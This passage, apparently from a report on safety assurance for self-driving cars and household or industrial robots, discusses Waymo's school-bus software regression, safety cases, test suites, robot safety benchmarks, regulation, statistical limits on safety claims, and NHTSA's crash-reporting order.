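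A stopping rule also requires a version to return to, so the company has to keep the previous one installable. This may be difficult if it has since changed the maps or replaced a sensor. NHTSA asked Waymo whether its modified components could be interchanged with earlier versions, and when it had withdrawn the earlier ones. The previous version may also contain faults that the new one fixed. If neither version is acceptable, the company can narrow the operating limits until it has a better one. For Waymo that autumn, this would have meant keeping cars away from school buses at the start and end of the school day.

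According to Waymo's filing, its Field Safety Committee approved the hotfix and its Safety Board approved the recall. A release record should go further and name a person, preferably one whose pay does not depend on the release date. That person should sign for a specific version within specific operating limits, and for a written list of known weaknesses.

### Release criteria and safety cases

Waymo's twelve published acceptance criteria include predicted collisions, obedience to road rules and how much the cars impede other traffic. Scoring these separately is useful because, in a combined score, an improvement in one can hide a decline in another. In the August release, a feature meant to keep the cars from impeding other vehicles overrode a road rule.

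The company also needs to compare the retrained version with both human drivers and its predecessor. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million such violations a year in the United States. That comparison helps show whether the cars make roads safer overall. But a version can be better than human drivers and still worse than its predecessor, and only a comparison with the predecessor will reveal a regression.

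*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) adds a check after release, when the company monitors whether the cars meet the metrics it used to approve them. If the company approved a release on the assumption that its cars stay stopped for school buses, the first car to leave early shows that the assumption was wrong, even if no one was hurt.

A safety case puts such assumptions in writing. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that follow UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, build a safety case, have it assessed independently and track indicators that would show when its assumptions no longer hold. The standard doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance, so a company can follow it and still choose weak targets. Part of a safety case for school buses might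 look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a school bus with active signals | Tests on many bus types and light patterns | A car that passes without slowing |
| No other feature makes it leave early | Replays that run until the arm folds | A change to the predictions those features use |
| Remote staff do not release it by mistake | Staff tests with known answers | A wrong answer like the one on January 12 |

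The August release changed the predictions that the middle claim relied on, so evidence from the earlier version no longer supported that claim. A good safety case links each piece of evidence to the components it depends on. When engineers change a component, they can use the links to find which tests to repeat.

California now requires companies to describe their safety case when they apply for a deployment permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules, and the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists what the description must cover: functional safety, the safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. Functional safety covers faults such as a failed sensor, while the safety of the intended function covers functional insufficiencies,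 the term NHTSA used for cars that interfere at emergency scenes. The bus regression is mostly a functional insufficiency.

In California, a company that applies to change its permit's operational parameters must describe an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, have driven at least 25,000 autonomous test miles. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies must refine a safety case throughout the system's life, and that the department prescribes no single standard because no overarching one exists. The department asks companies to describe how the evidence supports the case, not to submit all the evidence, though it may consult outside experts. This is a reasonable way to review a company's methods. It is much less likely to catch one bad interaction between two features, and companies release software far more often than they submit permit applications,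 so they still do most of the checking themselves.

### Why a fixed test suite covers less for robots

A robotaxi does the same task in new surroundings, but a general-purpose robot also gets new tasks. A household robot that handles only 50 objects on 20 surfaces, with 10 kinds of request and 5 lighting conditions, faces 50,000 combinations. A suite of 1,000 tests would cover 2% of them. Testing every combination once, at two minutes each, would take nearly 1,700 hours, and one success on each would be weak evidence of reliability.

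Recordings are also less useful for testing robots. A car's recording of a school bus remains realistic as long as the new software keeps the car where it was in the recording. In a robot's recording, a mug moves because of how the old policy gripped it, so once the new policy grips it differently, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Engineers have to repeat the task on a real robot or in a simulator that models contact well.

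A fixed test suite loses value over time. If the company keeps adding its test failures to the training data, the policy will learn the test kitchen, and its scores will rise faster than its performance in other kitchens. The company should therefore withhold some tests from the training team and generate new ones for each release, with unfamiliar objects and differently worded requests. It can also check in every test that the robot follows a few general rules, such as keeping its hand below the force limit and keeping hot liquids away from people. These rules also apply to tasks that nobody thought to include in the suite.

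Narrow operating limits are still the most effective measure, because a robot that only clears plates and folds laundry needs far fewer tests than one that accepts any request. The maker should also set a minimum score for each hazardous task instead of relying on an average, since better towel folding does not make up for worse knife handling.

### Safety benchmarks for robots

Most public safety benchmarks for embodied models test whether a model recognises a dangerous request or situation. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), Yin, Pang and colleagues gave planning agents 750 tasks in simulated homes, 450 of them hazardous. The most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. Developers have since replaced the models behind those agents, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems. The method remains useful because it also includes safe tasks,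 so refusing everything lowers a robot's score.

*IS-Bench* (2025) tests whether an agent doing household tasks reduces each safety risk at the right moment. For example, turning off the stove only after putting a cloth beside it is too late. The benchmark has 161 simulated scenarios containing 388 risks. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark (2025) draws partly on hospital injury reports, so it is more likely to cover the accidents people have at home.

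These benchmarks mainly test judgement. A model can correctly answer that a knife should not point at a child and still control its arm so badly that the knife does. *SafeVLA* (2025) comes closer to measuring physical safety because it counts unsafe events while a vision-language-action model moves through simulated homes. Its training method limits the expected penalty for such events, and reduced that penalty by about 84% compared with an earlier method. But a simulated collision with a vase does not show how hard a particular robot's hand would hit a person.

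A robot maker can use public benchmarks to rule out a version that accepts obviously dangerous requests. Before approving a version, the maker also needs to test that version on its own hardware, with forces measured and the stop routine switched on. Counting unsafe contacts separately, which the AgiBot and Physical Intelligence experiments did not do, would probably help release decisions more than another benchmark of written questions.

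### What standards and the law ask of changing software

The main robot standards date from a time when engineers expected a robot's program to change less often. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the workplaces where companies install them. It relies on a risk assessment of the whole application and on tested safety functions, such as speed limits and protective stops. This works well with learned policies if those functions stay outside the model. The maker can then retrain the policy without changing the limits on speed and force, but must reconsider the risk assessment if the new policy moves the robot into different places or makes it handle different objects.

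ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants in the home. It treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, but it predates today's foundation models and has no procedure for approving new weights every few weeks. ISO 25785-1, still a draft, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, which includes most humanoids. Keeping safety functions separate from the learned software is harder for these robots. A release that changes how the robot balances can also change whether it can kneel safely, so the maker has to test the stop routine again.

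The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. It requires an independent body to assess, before sale, machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This could include a model that detects people and stops the robot, but would not include a policy that folds laundry if separate, conventional software enforces the safety limits. Makers therefore have a good reason to keep safety functions separate from the learned policy. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stays fixed on the robot and changes only when the company sends a new release.

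Under the regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after sale, including a digital one, also takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. A change counts only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require further protective measures. Retraining a tidying robot so that it can cook might count, but retraining that stays within a plan assessed at the start might not. Manufacturers must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, which would help investigators answer the question that arose in Austin about versions.

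### Approving a plan for future changes

US medical-device law has a more developed way to handle planned updates. The Food and Drug Administration can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device that uses AI. The plan describes the maker's planned changes, the data and tests for each, and the risks. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without filing a new application, though changes outside the plan may need one.

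A plan for a household robot might let the maker retrain the robot to grasp new kinds of crockery. It would rule out new tasks and higher force limits, set the tests and the stages of the rollout, and require the maker to report any version it withdrew. The regulator would examine the method once instead of examining every set of weights, and the maker would know in advance which changes it could release quickly.

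The plan would work only as well as its tests. Waymo's change to its predictions could well have counted as a routine improvement, and the bus fault would have passed unless the required tests continued until the bus folded its stop arm. A regulator would need the right to add tests after an incident and to suspend the plan when releases keep causing regressions. It would also need the power to approve robots before sale, which no US agency has for ordinary household robots. Until one does, a large customer such as a warehouse operator could write the same terms into its contract and refuse updates that fall outside them.

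## Calculating how much operation a safety claim needs

Once a new version is running on the whole fleet, it builds up a safety record. How much a company can claim from that record depends on exposure, which is the number of miles, hours or tasks over which it counts incidents. A robot that has worked for a week without hurting anyone may be very safe or just lucky. Engineers can use a short formula to calculate how dangerous it could still be.

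### The rule of three

Let λ be the true number of injuries per hour. If injuries happen independently of each other and the rate stays constant, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). Engineers look for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Under the rule of three, a fleet with no injuries in 100,000 hours can claim, with 95% confidence, that its injury rate is below 3 per 100,000 hours. With one injury in that time, the limit rises to about 4.7, and with two, to about 6.3.

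Fleets often break both assumptions. The rate can change with every release, so hours from the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. Injuries also aren't independent if a bad update or a power cut affects many robots at once. If injuries always came in groups of five, a record with no injuries would only show that there were fewer than 3/*n* such groups per hour. The upper limit on injuries would then be 15/*n* per hour, five times as high.

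### Miles needed to compare road deaths

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show that its cars are no worse, a company would need about

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the mileage for more common events and for stricter claims.

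| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no events occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

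The last row gives a company an 80% chance of proving its case. A larger improvement takes far fewer miles to prove.

Fleets are much larger than they were in 2016. Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take one week to drive the miles needed for a claim about injuries and about 70 weeks for a claim about deaths. Companies replace their software much sooner than that, so no single version is likely to drive enough miles to support a claim about deaths.

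### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a web page comparing its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It takes the human crash rates from police records for the same areas, leaves out freeways, and counts every crash in which a Waymo hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

The main independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

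A third analysis, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, uses insurance claims from 25.3 million miles. According to Human Progress, Waymo had nine property damage claims, where human drivers would have had about 78, and two injury claims, where they would have had about 26. Both injury claims were still open.

| Source | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
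| Waymo | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Waymo | Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Waymo | Crashes with any injury | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crashes that people would normally report to police | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 81% | 68% to 89% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | Property-damage claims | 88% | 78% to 95% |
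| Swiss Re and Waymo | Injury claims | 92% | 72% to 99% |

The intervals for Waymo's figures and for the insurance claims are calculated from the number of events, with the human rate treated as exact. This makes them slightly too narrow, but the reductions are so large that it hardly matters.

The improvement varies a lot between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 that human drivers would have had. For rear-end crashes, the reduction was 48%, from 169 to 88. Waymo's earlier, peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles also found a 96% reduction at intersections, which suggests that the advantage has lasted through many software versions.

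### How fair the comparison is

NHTSA estimates that human drivers don't report about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report much smaller incidents. Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash rate to account for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag-deployment or serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

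Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each reported incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They judged the answer to be yes or possibly yes for only 22% of the 736 incidents they kept, which came from all companies. The test is subjective, but its result agrees with Waymo's result for injuries, so neither method is likely to be badly wrong.

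Differences between roads are harder to adjust for. Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates from the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data doesn't record it. The choice of area matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS team, which used the whole urban area and didn't adjust for unreported crashes, got 1.27. Waymo does better than human drivers on either benchmark, but the size of its lead depends on which one is used.

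Empty cars also make the injury record look better. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS team's driverless crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes across all companies and found that 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, versus 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the claim that empty seats explain the whole result.

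Waymo wrote or co-wrote much of this research. It publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculations. The IIHS team reached similar conclusions with its own method, but still relied on Waymo's mileage and the companies' own incident descriptions. Jang found that such descriptions can mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the driverless car had hit the other party. A language model given only the descriptions identified seven of them.

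Jang's own comparison uses each crash type's share of all crashes, so it doesn't need mileage, which NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to supply. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. These shares don't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

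The evidence is thinnest for the worst outcomes. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on three crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo doesn't count a crash here until it has the police report, so the total could rise, and three more crashes would lower the reduction to 90%. It doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

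In the IIHS data, human drivers in those areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is higher than the RAND figure partly because it counts each vehicle in a crash and leaves out freeways, which are safer per mile. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A fleet with one or none over that distance would be significantly better than human drivers at the usual 95% standard, but a fleet with two would fall just short of that standard.

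Teoh and colleagues add that beating the average driver does not make a car "safe", because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more safety technology. Waymo (2024) reported that its cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars. This comparison addresses the objection about old cars, but its benchmark still includes bad drivers.

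All these studies combine many software versions. Waymo correctly says that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and it adds that recent miles dominate the total. The combined record is good evidence that Waymo's way of developing software has worked, but one bad release could easily go unnoticed in it. At its 2026 pace and average crash rate, Waymo would have about 21 injury crashes in eight weeks. A version twice as dangerous would have about 42, which would be hard to miss, but one that was a quarter worse would have about 26, which is within normal variation.

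### A fleet of 1,000 robots

Robot makers have far less exposure to work with. Imagine a company with 1,000 robots that each work 10 hours a day and get a new version every 14 days. Each version then gathers

1,000 × 10 × 14 = 140,000 hours

If nobody is hurt, the rule of three puts the injury rate below about 2.1 per 100,000 hours.

For comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives a rate of 2.3 recordable cases per 100 full-time workers in US private industry in 2025. Recordable cases are mostly those that need more than first aid or keep someone from their normal work. A hundred full-time workers put in 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is 1.15 per 100,000 hours. To show that its robots are no worse, the company would need

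3 / 0.0000115 ≈ 261,000 hours

without an injury. That would take the fleet about 26 days, but the company replaces the software after 14. A single injury would raise the requirement to about 412,000 hours.

The answer changes with the industry.

| Human baseline, 2025 | Cases per 100,000 hours | Injury-free hours needed | Days for this fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehousing and storage (injuries only) | 2.2 | 136,000 | 14 |
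| Manufacturing | 1.25 | 240,000 | 24 |
| All private industry | 1.15 | 261,000 | 26 |
| Finance and insurance | 0.15 | 2,000,000 | 200 |

The company could use the same clean record to claim that it matches the safety of warehouse work, but not that of factory work. It should therefore choose the baseline before it sees the results.

A robot also needs to be much safer than the baseline to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate were exactly 1.15, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 261,000 hours without an injury. At half that rate the chance would be 22%, and at a tenth of it, 74%.

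The company should also count only the hours in which a robot could have hurt someone. If its robots spend 90% of their time behind fences or in empty rooms, only 14,000 of the 140,000 hours were near people, and the limit for those hours is about 21 injuries per 100,000 hours. The overall record would greatly understate the possible risk of moving the robots into a busy shop.

### Choosing a human baseline for robots

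Governments have recorded drivers' crashes and mileage for decades, but nobody has comparable figures for how often people hurt someone while clearing tables or carrying boxes. Drivers also all do roughly the same job, while robots do different ones, so an hour of folding towels and an hour of moving hot pans shouldn't count as equal exposure.

Workplace injury rates are the easiest substitute, but they include injuries from every cause, such as falls and back strain, while the robot's rate includes only injuries that involve the robot. Someone who works beside one robot all day would face its risk on top of the job's usual risks, so a robot that matched the industry rate could double that person's risk of injury. The robot might also lower that risk by taking over heavy lifting.

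A fairer workplace test compares all injuries at sites with robots to those at similar sites without them, for the same amount of work. This counts both the harm robots cause and the harm they prevent. The test needs many sites, because a warehouse with 1,000 full-time workers would have about 44 injuries a year at the industry rate, and anywhere from 32 to 59 would be consistent with no change. Insurers could help by comparing workers' compensation claims, much as Swiss Re did with liability claims for cars.

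Researchers could estimate a rough injury rate for cooking or cleaning at home by combining hospital records of household accidents with surveys of how long people spend on chores. This rate would miss injuries that people treat themselves, while a robot's log may include every bump. Researchers comparing people with robots should therefore count only injuries that needed medical care.

Robot makers also need to avoid measuring severity by what happens to the machine. In Jang's data, only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other party's vehicle in 159, probably because companies collect any car that can't resume driving by itself. Counting robots sent for repair after a fall would be misleading in the same way, because the fall may have hurt nobody.

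### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Discarding earlier data after each release loses useful information, since most updates leave much of a robot's behaviour unchanged. With Bayesian methods, engineers start with an estimate of the injury rate based on earlier evidence and update it with new data. They can also give old data less weight, for example by using the power prior, a method from clinical trials.

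Let *w* be the weight of the previous version's data, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (treat it as new). A common choice is to describe the uncertain injury rate with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. It has two settings, which work like a count of injuries and a count of hours:

injuries = *a* + *w* × old injuries + new injuries

hours = *b* + *w* × old hours + new hours

Here *a* and *b* describe what engineers believed before they had any data. Setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 treats all rates as equally plausible. If there have been no injuries, the 95% limit is then 3 divided by the weighted hours, which is the rule of three again.

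Suppose the robot company halves the weight of old data with every release. After four versions without an injury, it has

140,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛) = 262,500 weighted hours

This is just enough to match the private-industry rate after eight weeks, which the robots would otherwise never do. With a weight of 0.2 per release, the total could never exceed 175,000 hours, however long the robots worked safely. The claim therefore depends on the weight the company chose, and the company needs to justify that weight based on what changed in the update.

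Giving all evidence from before an update the same weight is usually too crude. After Waymo's August 2025 release, its old record at school buses deserved almost no weight, but its record on other hazards may still have been useful. Similarly, a robot maker that retrains only the grasping policy can keep most of its evidence about the emergency brake. Old injuries should keep their full weight until the company has shown that it fixed the cause, because otherwise it could erase a bad record just by releasing updates.

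Changing the operating limits also weakens old evidence, even if the software stays the same. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) deals with this problem for insurers, who must decide how far a driving record from one set of conditions applies to another.

Tests can supply some of the starting evidence. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a track. It estimated about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Tests like these can quickly show that a system is unsafe, but they are less convincing as proof that one is safe, because a very low estimated crash rate depends heavily on how realistic the test is.

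### Leading indicators

Companies can also learn faster by counting events that happen more often than injuries, such as hard stops for cars or contact above a force limit for robots. Many of these events are near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. A measurement that changes before the number of injuries does is called a leading indicator.

For example, a robot maker's earlier versions might have worked for a million hours, with 500 contacts above the force limit and five injuries from those contacts. One such contact in 100 caused an injury. If the new version has 30 in its 140,000 hours, the company would predict

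30 × 1/100 = 0.3 injuries

or about 0.2 per 100,000 hours. With only five past injuries, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%, which gives a range of roughly 0.07 to 0.5 per 100,000 hours. Even the top of that range is much lower than the 2.1 from the rule of three.

This prediction works only if contacts remain as dangerous as before. A retrained robot might touch people half as often but move faster when it does. Moving 40% faster roughly doubles the energy of an impact, so the danger could stay the same or increase even as the count falls. The company should record how hard each contact was and which part of the body was hit, as well as whether the contact passed the limit.

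*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) proposed a similar shortcut for cars, counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. About a million miles would then be enough for a comparison. This is a sensible first check, but crashes are a poor guide to deaths if driverless cars have a different mix of crashes, as Jang found. Many of their crashes are also very minor. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

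Hard stops are even more difficult to interpret. A car may brake hard because it detected a child late, because another driver cut in, or because it misclassified a plastic bag as an obstacle. Uber suppressed emergency braking in its test cars, which would have lowered a simple count of hard stops while making the cars more dangerous. Engineers need to separate necessary stops from false alarms, and to look for cases where the machine should have stopped but didn't.

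Before relying on an indicator, a company should check whether past versions with higher counts also caused more injuries, after adjusting for operating hours and tasks. A new fleet won't have had enough injuries for this check. The company can still use the indicator to stop a release that looks worse, but it can't yet claim that a lower count means fewer injuries. Even a proven indicator needs checking again after a major update, and the training team shouldn't use it as the only target, because a policy trained to avoid readings above 100 newtons may learn to press at 99.

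## Reporting self-driving crashes and failures

Independent comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers rely on crash reports that the companies file themselves. NHTSA has required these reports since 2021. The current order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), dates from April 2025 and runs for three years.

### Who must report, and when the clock starts

The order applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it, which include vehicle makers, suppliers of driving software and operators of driverless fleets. There were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's notice about renewing the programme, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Car owners and dealers don't have to report. The order covers automated driving systems, including prototypes with a safety driver, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under human supervision, such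 as Tesla's Full Self-Driving. If several companies share responsibility for a car, one report is enough unless another company has materially different information.

A company's reporting deadline is counted from the day it receives "notice" of a crash. Notice means information from any source and in any form, such as data from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company has to report even if it disagrees with the information or hasn't verified it, because NHTSA wants to hear about crashes while the evidence is fresh. If some details are missing on the due date, the company files what it has and explains the gaps.

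This rule's weakness is that a company can avoid notice of crashes by not looking for them. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the data link to send crash information. It learned of one crash from social media two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators called after a month. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to make companies search for crashes if they have the technical means, but NHTSA kept its definition of notice. This weakness matters much less for robotaxis, because their operators monitor them closely.

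### The 30-second window

Companies report a crash only if the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Trying to switch the system on also counts, even if it does not engage.

A crash in October 2021 shows why the window is useful. A Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), small rounding errors had made the software wrongly conclude that the car's location data did not match. A rule that counted only crashes with the system engaged at impact would have missed this one, even though the software caused it.

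The window also includes crashes that had little to do with the software, such as one where a person had been driving for 25 seconds. IIHS (2026), the insurers' research institute, therefore asked NHTSA to record which level of automation was in use immediately before impact. Researchers could then separate these crashes from the others without shortening the window.

### Two deadlines

| | Due five calendar days after notice | Due on the 15th of the following month |
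|---|---|---|
| Automated driving system | Death, hospital treatment, a vulnerable road user struck, an airbag deployed or a vehicle towed | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the company's car was the only vehicle involved or struck something |
| Driver assistance | The same, except for towing | Nothing |

Vulnerable road users include pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The five-day criteria apply to every person and vehicle in the crash, so an airbag deploying in the other car is enough to meet them. A company's car can count as "involved" without touching anything if someone alleges that its driving contributed to the crash.

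Suppose a robotaxi company has three crashes on public roads in October 2026:

1. On Thursday, October 1, a van bumps a driverless car that is waiting at a red light. The repair will cost $600.
2. On Friday, October 2, a test driver takes over from the software and scrapes a bollard 20 seconds later, causing $300 of damage.
3. On Saturday, October 3, a driverless car changes lanes abruptly. A van swerves to avoid it and knocks over a cyclist, bending her wheel. The driverless car touches nothing and drives on. The company finds out on Monday from a bystander's video.

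| Crash | Report | Deadline | Deciding facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | None | None | Another vehicle struck the car, and the damage is below $1,000 |
| Bollard | Monthly | Monday, November 16 | No other vehicle was involved, and the software was on within the 30 seconds |
| Cyclist | Five-day | Saturday, October 10 | The car may have contributed, and the van struck a vulnerable road user |

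Monthly deadlines that fall on a weekend move to the next business day, but five-day deadlines do not. The company must therefore file early or have someone who can file on a Saturday.

New facts can change these answers. If the company has the car at the red light towed because the bump knocked a sensor out of line, it must report that crash within five days. The same deadline applies if the van's driver later says he went to hospital with neck pain, and the five days start when the company hears about it. If the cyclist's lawyer writes on October 20 that the cyclist broke her wrist, the company must update its report by November 16. Updates are due only for crashes on the five-day track, and only when certain facts change, such as the worst injury alleged or the description of what happened. Claims staff and customer support therefore need a quick way to pass information to whoever files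 the reports.

Companies now have five days instead of one to report deaths, hospital injuries and crashes involving vulnerable road users. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available every weekend and holiday, while the agency often took several days to follow up. NHTSA adds that most companies contact it directly after a serious crash anyway. This is a reasonable argument for the typical case, but a deadline matters most for companies that are reluctant to report.

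### Late reports

A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Penalties have been much smaller in practice. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, agreed in 2024 to pay $1.5 million for incomplete reports about a crash that injured a pedestrian.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after receiving many reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. Most of those reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla told the agency that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem. Some of the late reports arrived in a single batch, which is consistent with a technical fault, but a fault in the reporting system is still a compliance failure.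 NHTSA defines notice broadly, so an unread crash message on a company's server probably counts.

Reporting delays of several months are especially harmful when a fleet's software changes every few weeks. By the time NHTSA reads the report, the software version involved in the crash may no longer be in use, and other cars may have repeated the mistake. A company can guard against this by testing its reporting system as it tests its driving software. For example, it could send a simulated crash message from a car each week and check that a draft report appears. It could also compare its reports with its repair bills and insurance claims. NHTSA makes similar checks for missing reports using police records, news stories and consumer complaints.

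### What the reports have achieved

NHTSA has reviewed thousands of reports since 2021 and calls them a primary source of information about possible defects. Its earlier system was much slower because manufacturers reported deaths and injuries only once a quarter. They also reported them only when someone alleged a defect, and didn't identify which vehicles had automated driving.

NHTSA says that crash reports on driver assistance have informed numerous investigations. In October 2024, for example, it began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving after finding four reports of Teslas crashing in sun glare, fog or other poor visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Local police might have seen each crash as an isolated accident, but the shared reporting format let NHTSA see what the crashes had in common.

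It is harder to tell whether the reports lead to recalls, because investigators combine them with other evidence. Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in 2025 over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had been investigating the problem for a year, using Waymo's reports and other sources. Pony.ai recalled three vehicles after its 2021 crash, but it had already corrected the code straight after the crash. The reports are probably most useful for finding a pattern that a company has missed or been slow to act on.

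### What the reports cannot show

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. According to the Assembly committee's paper, companies had reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. These totals mainly reflect where the cars operate, so they aren't evidence that California is three times as dangerous for driverless cars as Arizona.

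Differences in data collection distort the counts too. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call, because it knows about more of them. IIHS excluded a quarter of the unique records it examined because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving or there had been no crash. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold their descriptions of what happened, which makes errors harder for outsiders to find.

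The Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) asked NHTSA to collect monthly miles and hours from commercial driverless fleets. It pointed out that fleet operators already track their mileage and that Waymo and Tesla voluntarily publish some of it. IIHS made a similar request.

NHTSA declined to require companies to report mileage. It describes its crash-reporting order as an early warning of defects, not a means of comparing companies, and says it can ask for mileage once an investigation begins. But mileage would also help with early warning. If a company reports 20 crashes in one quarter and 40 in the next, NHTSA needs the mileage to tell whether the software has become worse or the fleet has doubled. Companies could easily supply a monthly figure for each state, so the refusal is hard to justify by the work involved.

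### Minor crashes and near misses

The $1,000 threshold removes many reports of stationary cars that other drivers bump into. NHTSA says these "fender benders" rarely lead to anything it can act on. The Virginia department disagrees, citing a 2021 study in which other vehicles struck automated cars from behind at five times the national average. A car that brakes for no good reason may get hit from behind repeatedly.

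AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor-vehicle administrators, says that a self-driving car's failure to avoid someone else's mistake can also reveal a defect. One scratched bumper is weak evidence of a defect, but a hundred at similar junctions would be worth investigating. NHTSA could keep its reporting threshold and still ask for a monthly count of the crashes below it.

Near misses are harder to define. In *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, Marsh (2026) wanted companies to report near misses that their system should have avoided, and to publish the number of miles driven per safety incident. Marsh, who runs the company Robo Shepherd, also suggested counting the crashes that the software prevented. Companies would have to judge for themselves what their software "should" have avoided and what would have happened if it had not acted, so the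 company that reports most candidly could end up with the worst record.

NHTSA replied that reporting near misses would increase the burden on industry. It currently expects all companies together to file 9,574 reports and updates a year under the order. At about two hours each, plus a little time for new accounts, that comes to 19,208 hours. If Waymo had to report one near miss for every 10,000 miles, it would file 390 reports a week at its mid-2026 pace of 3.9 million miles a week. At two hours each, those would take 780 hours a week, or more than 40,000 hours a year, about twice NHTSA's current estimate for the whole industry.

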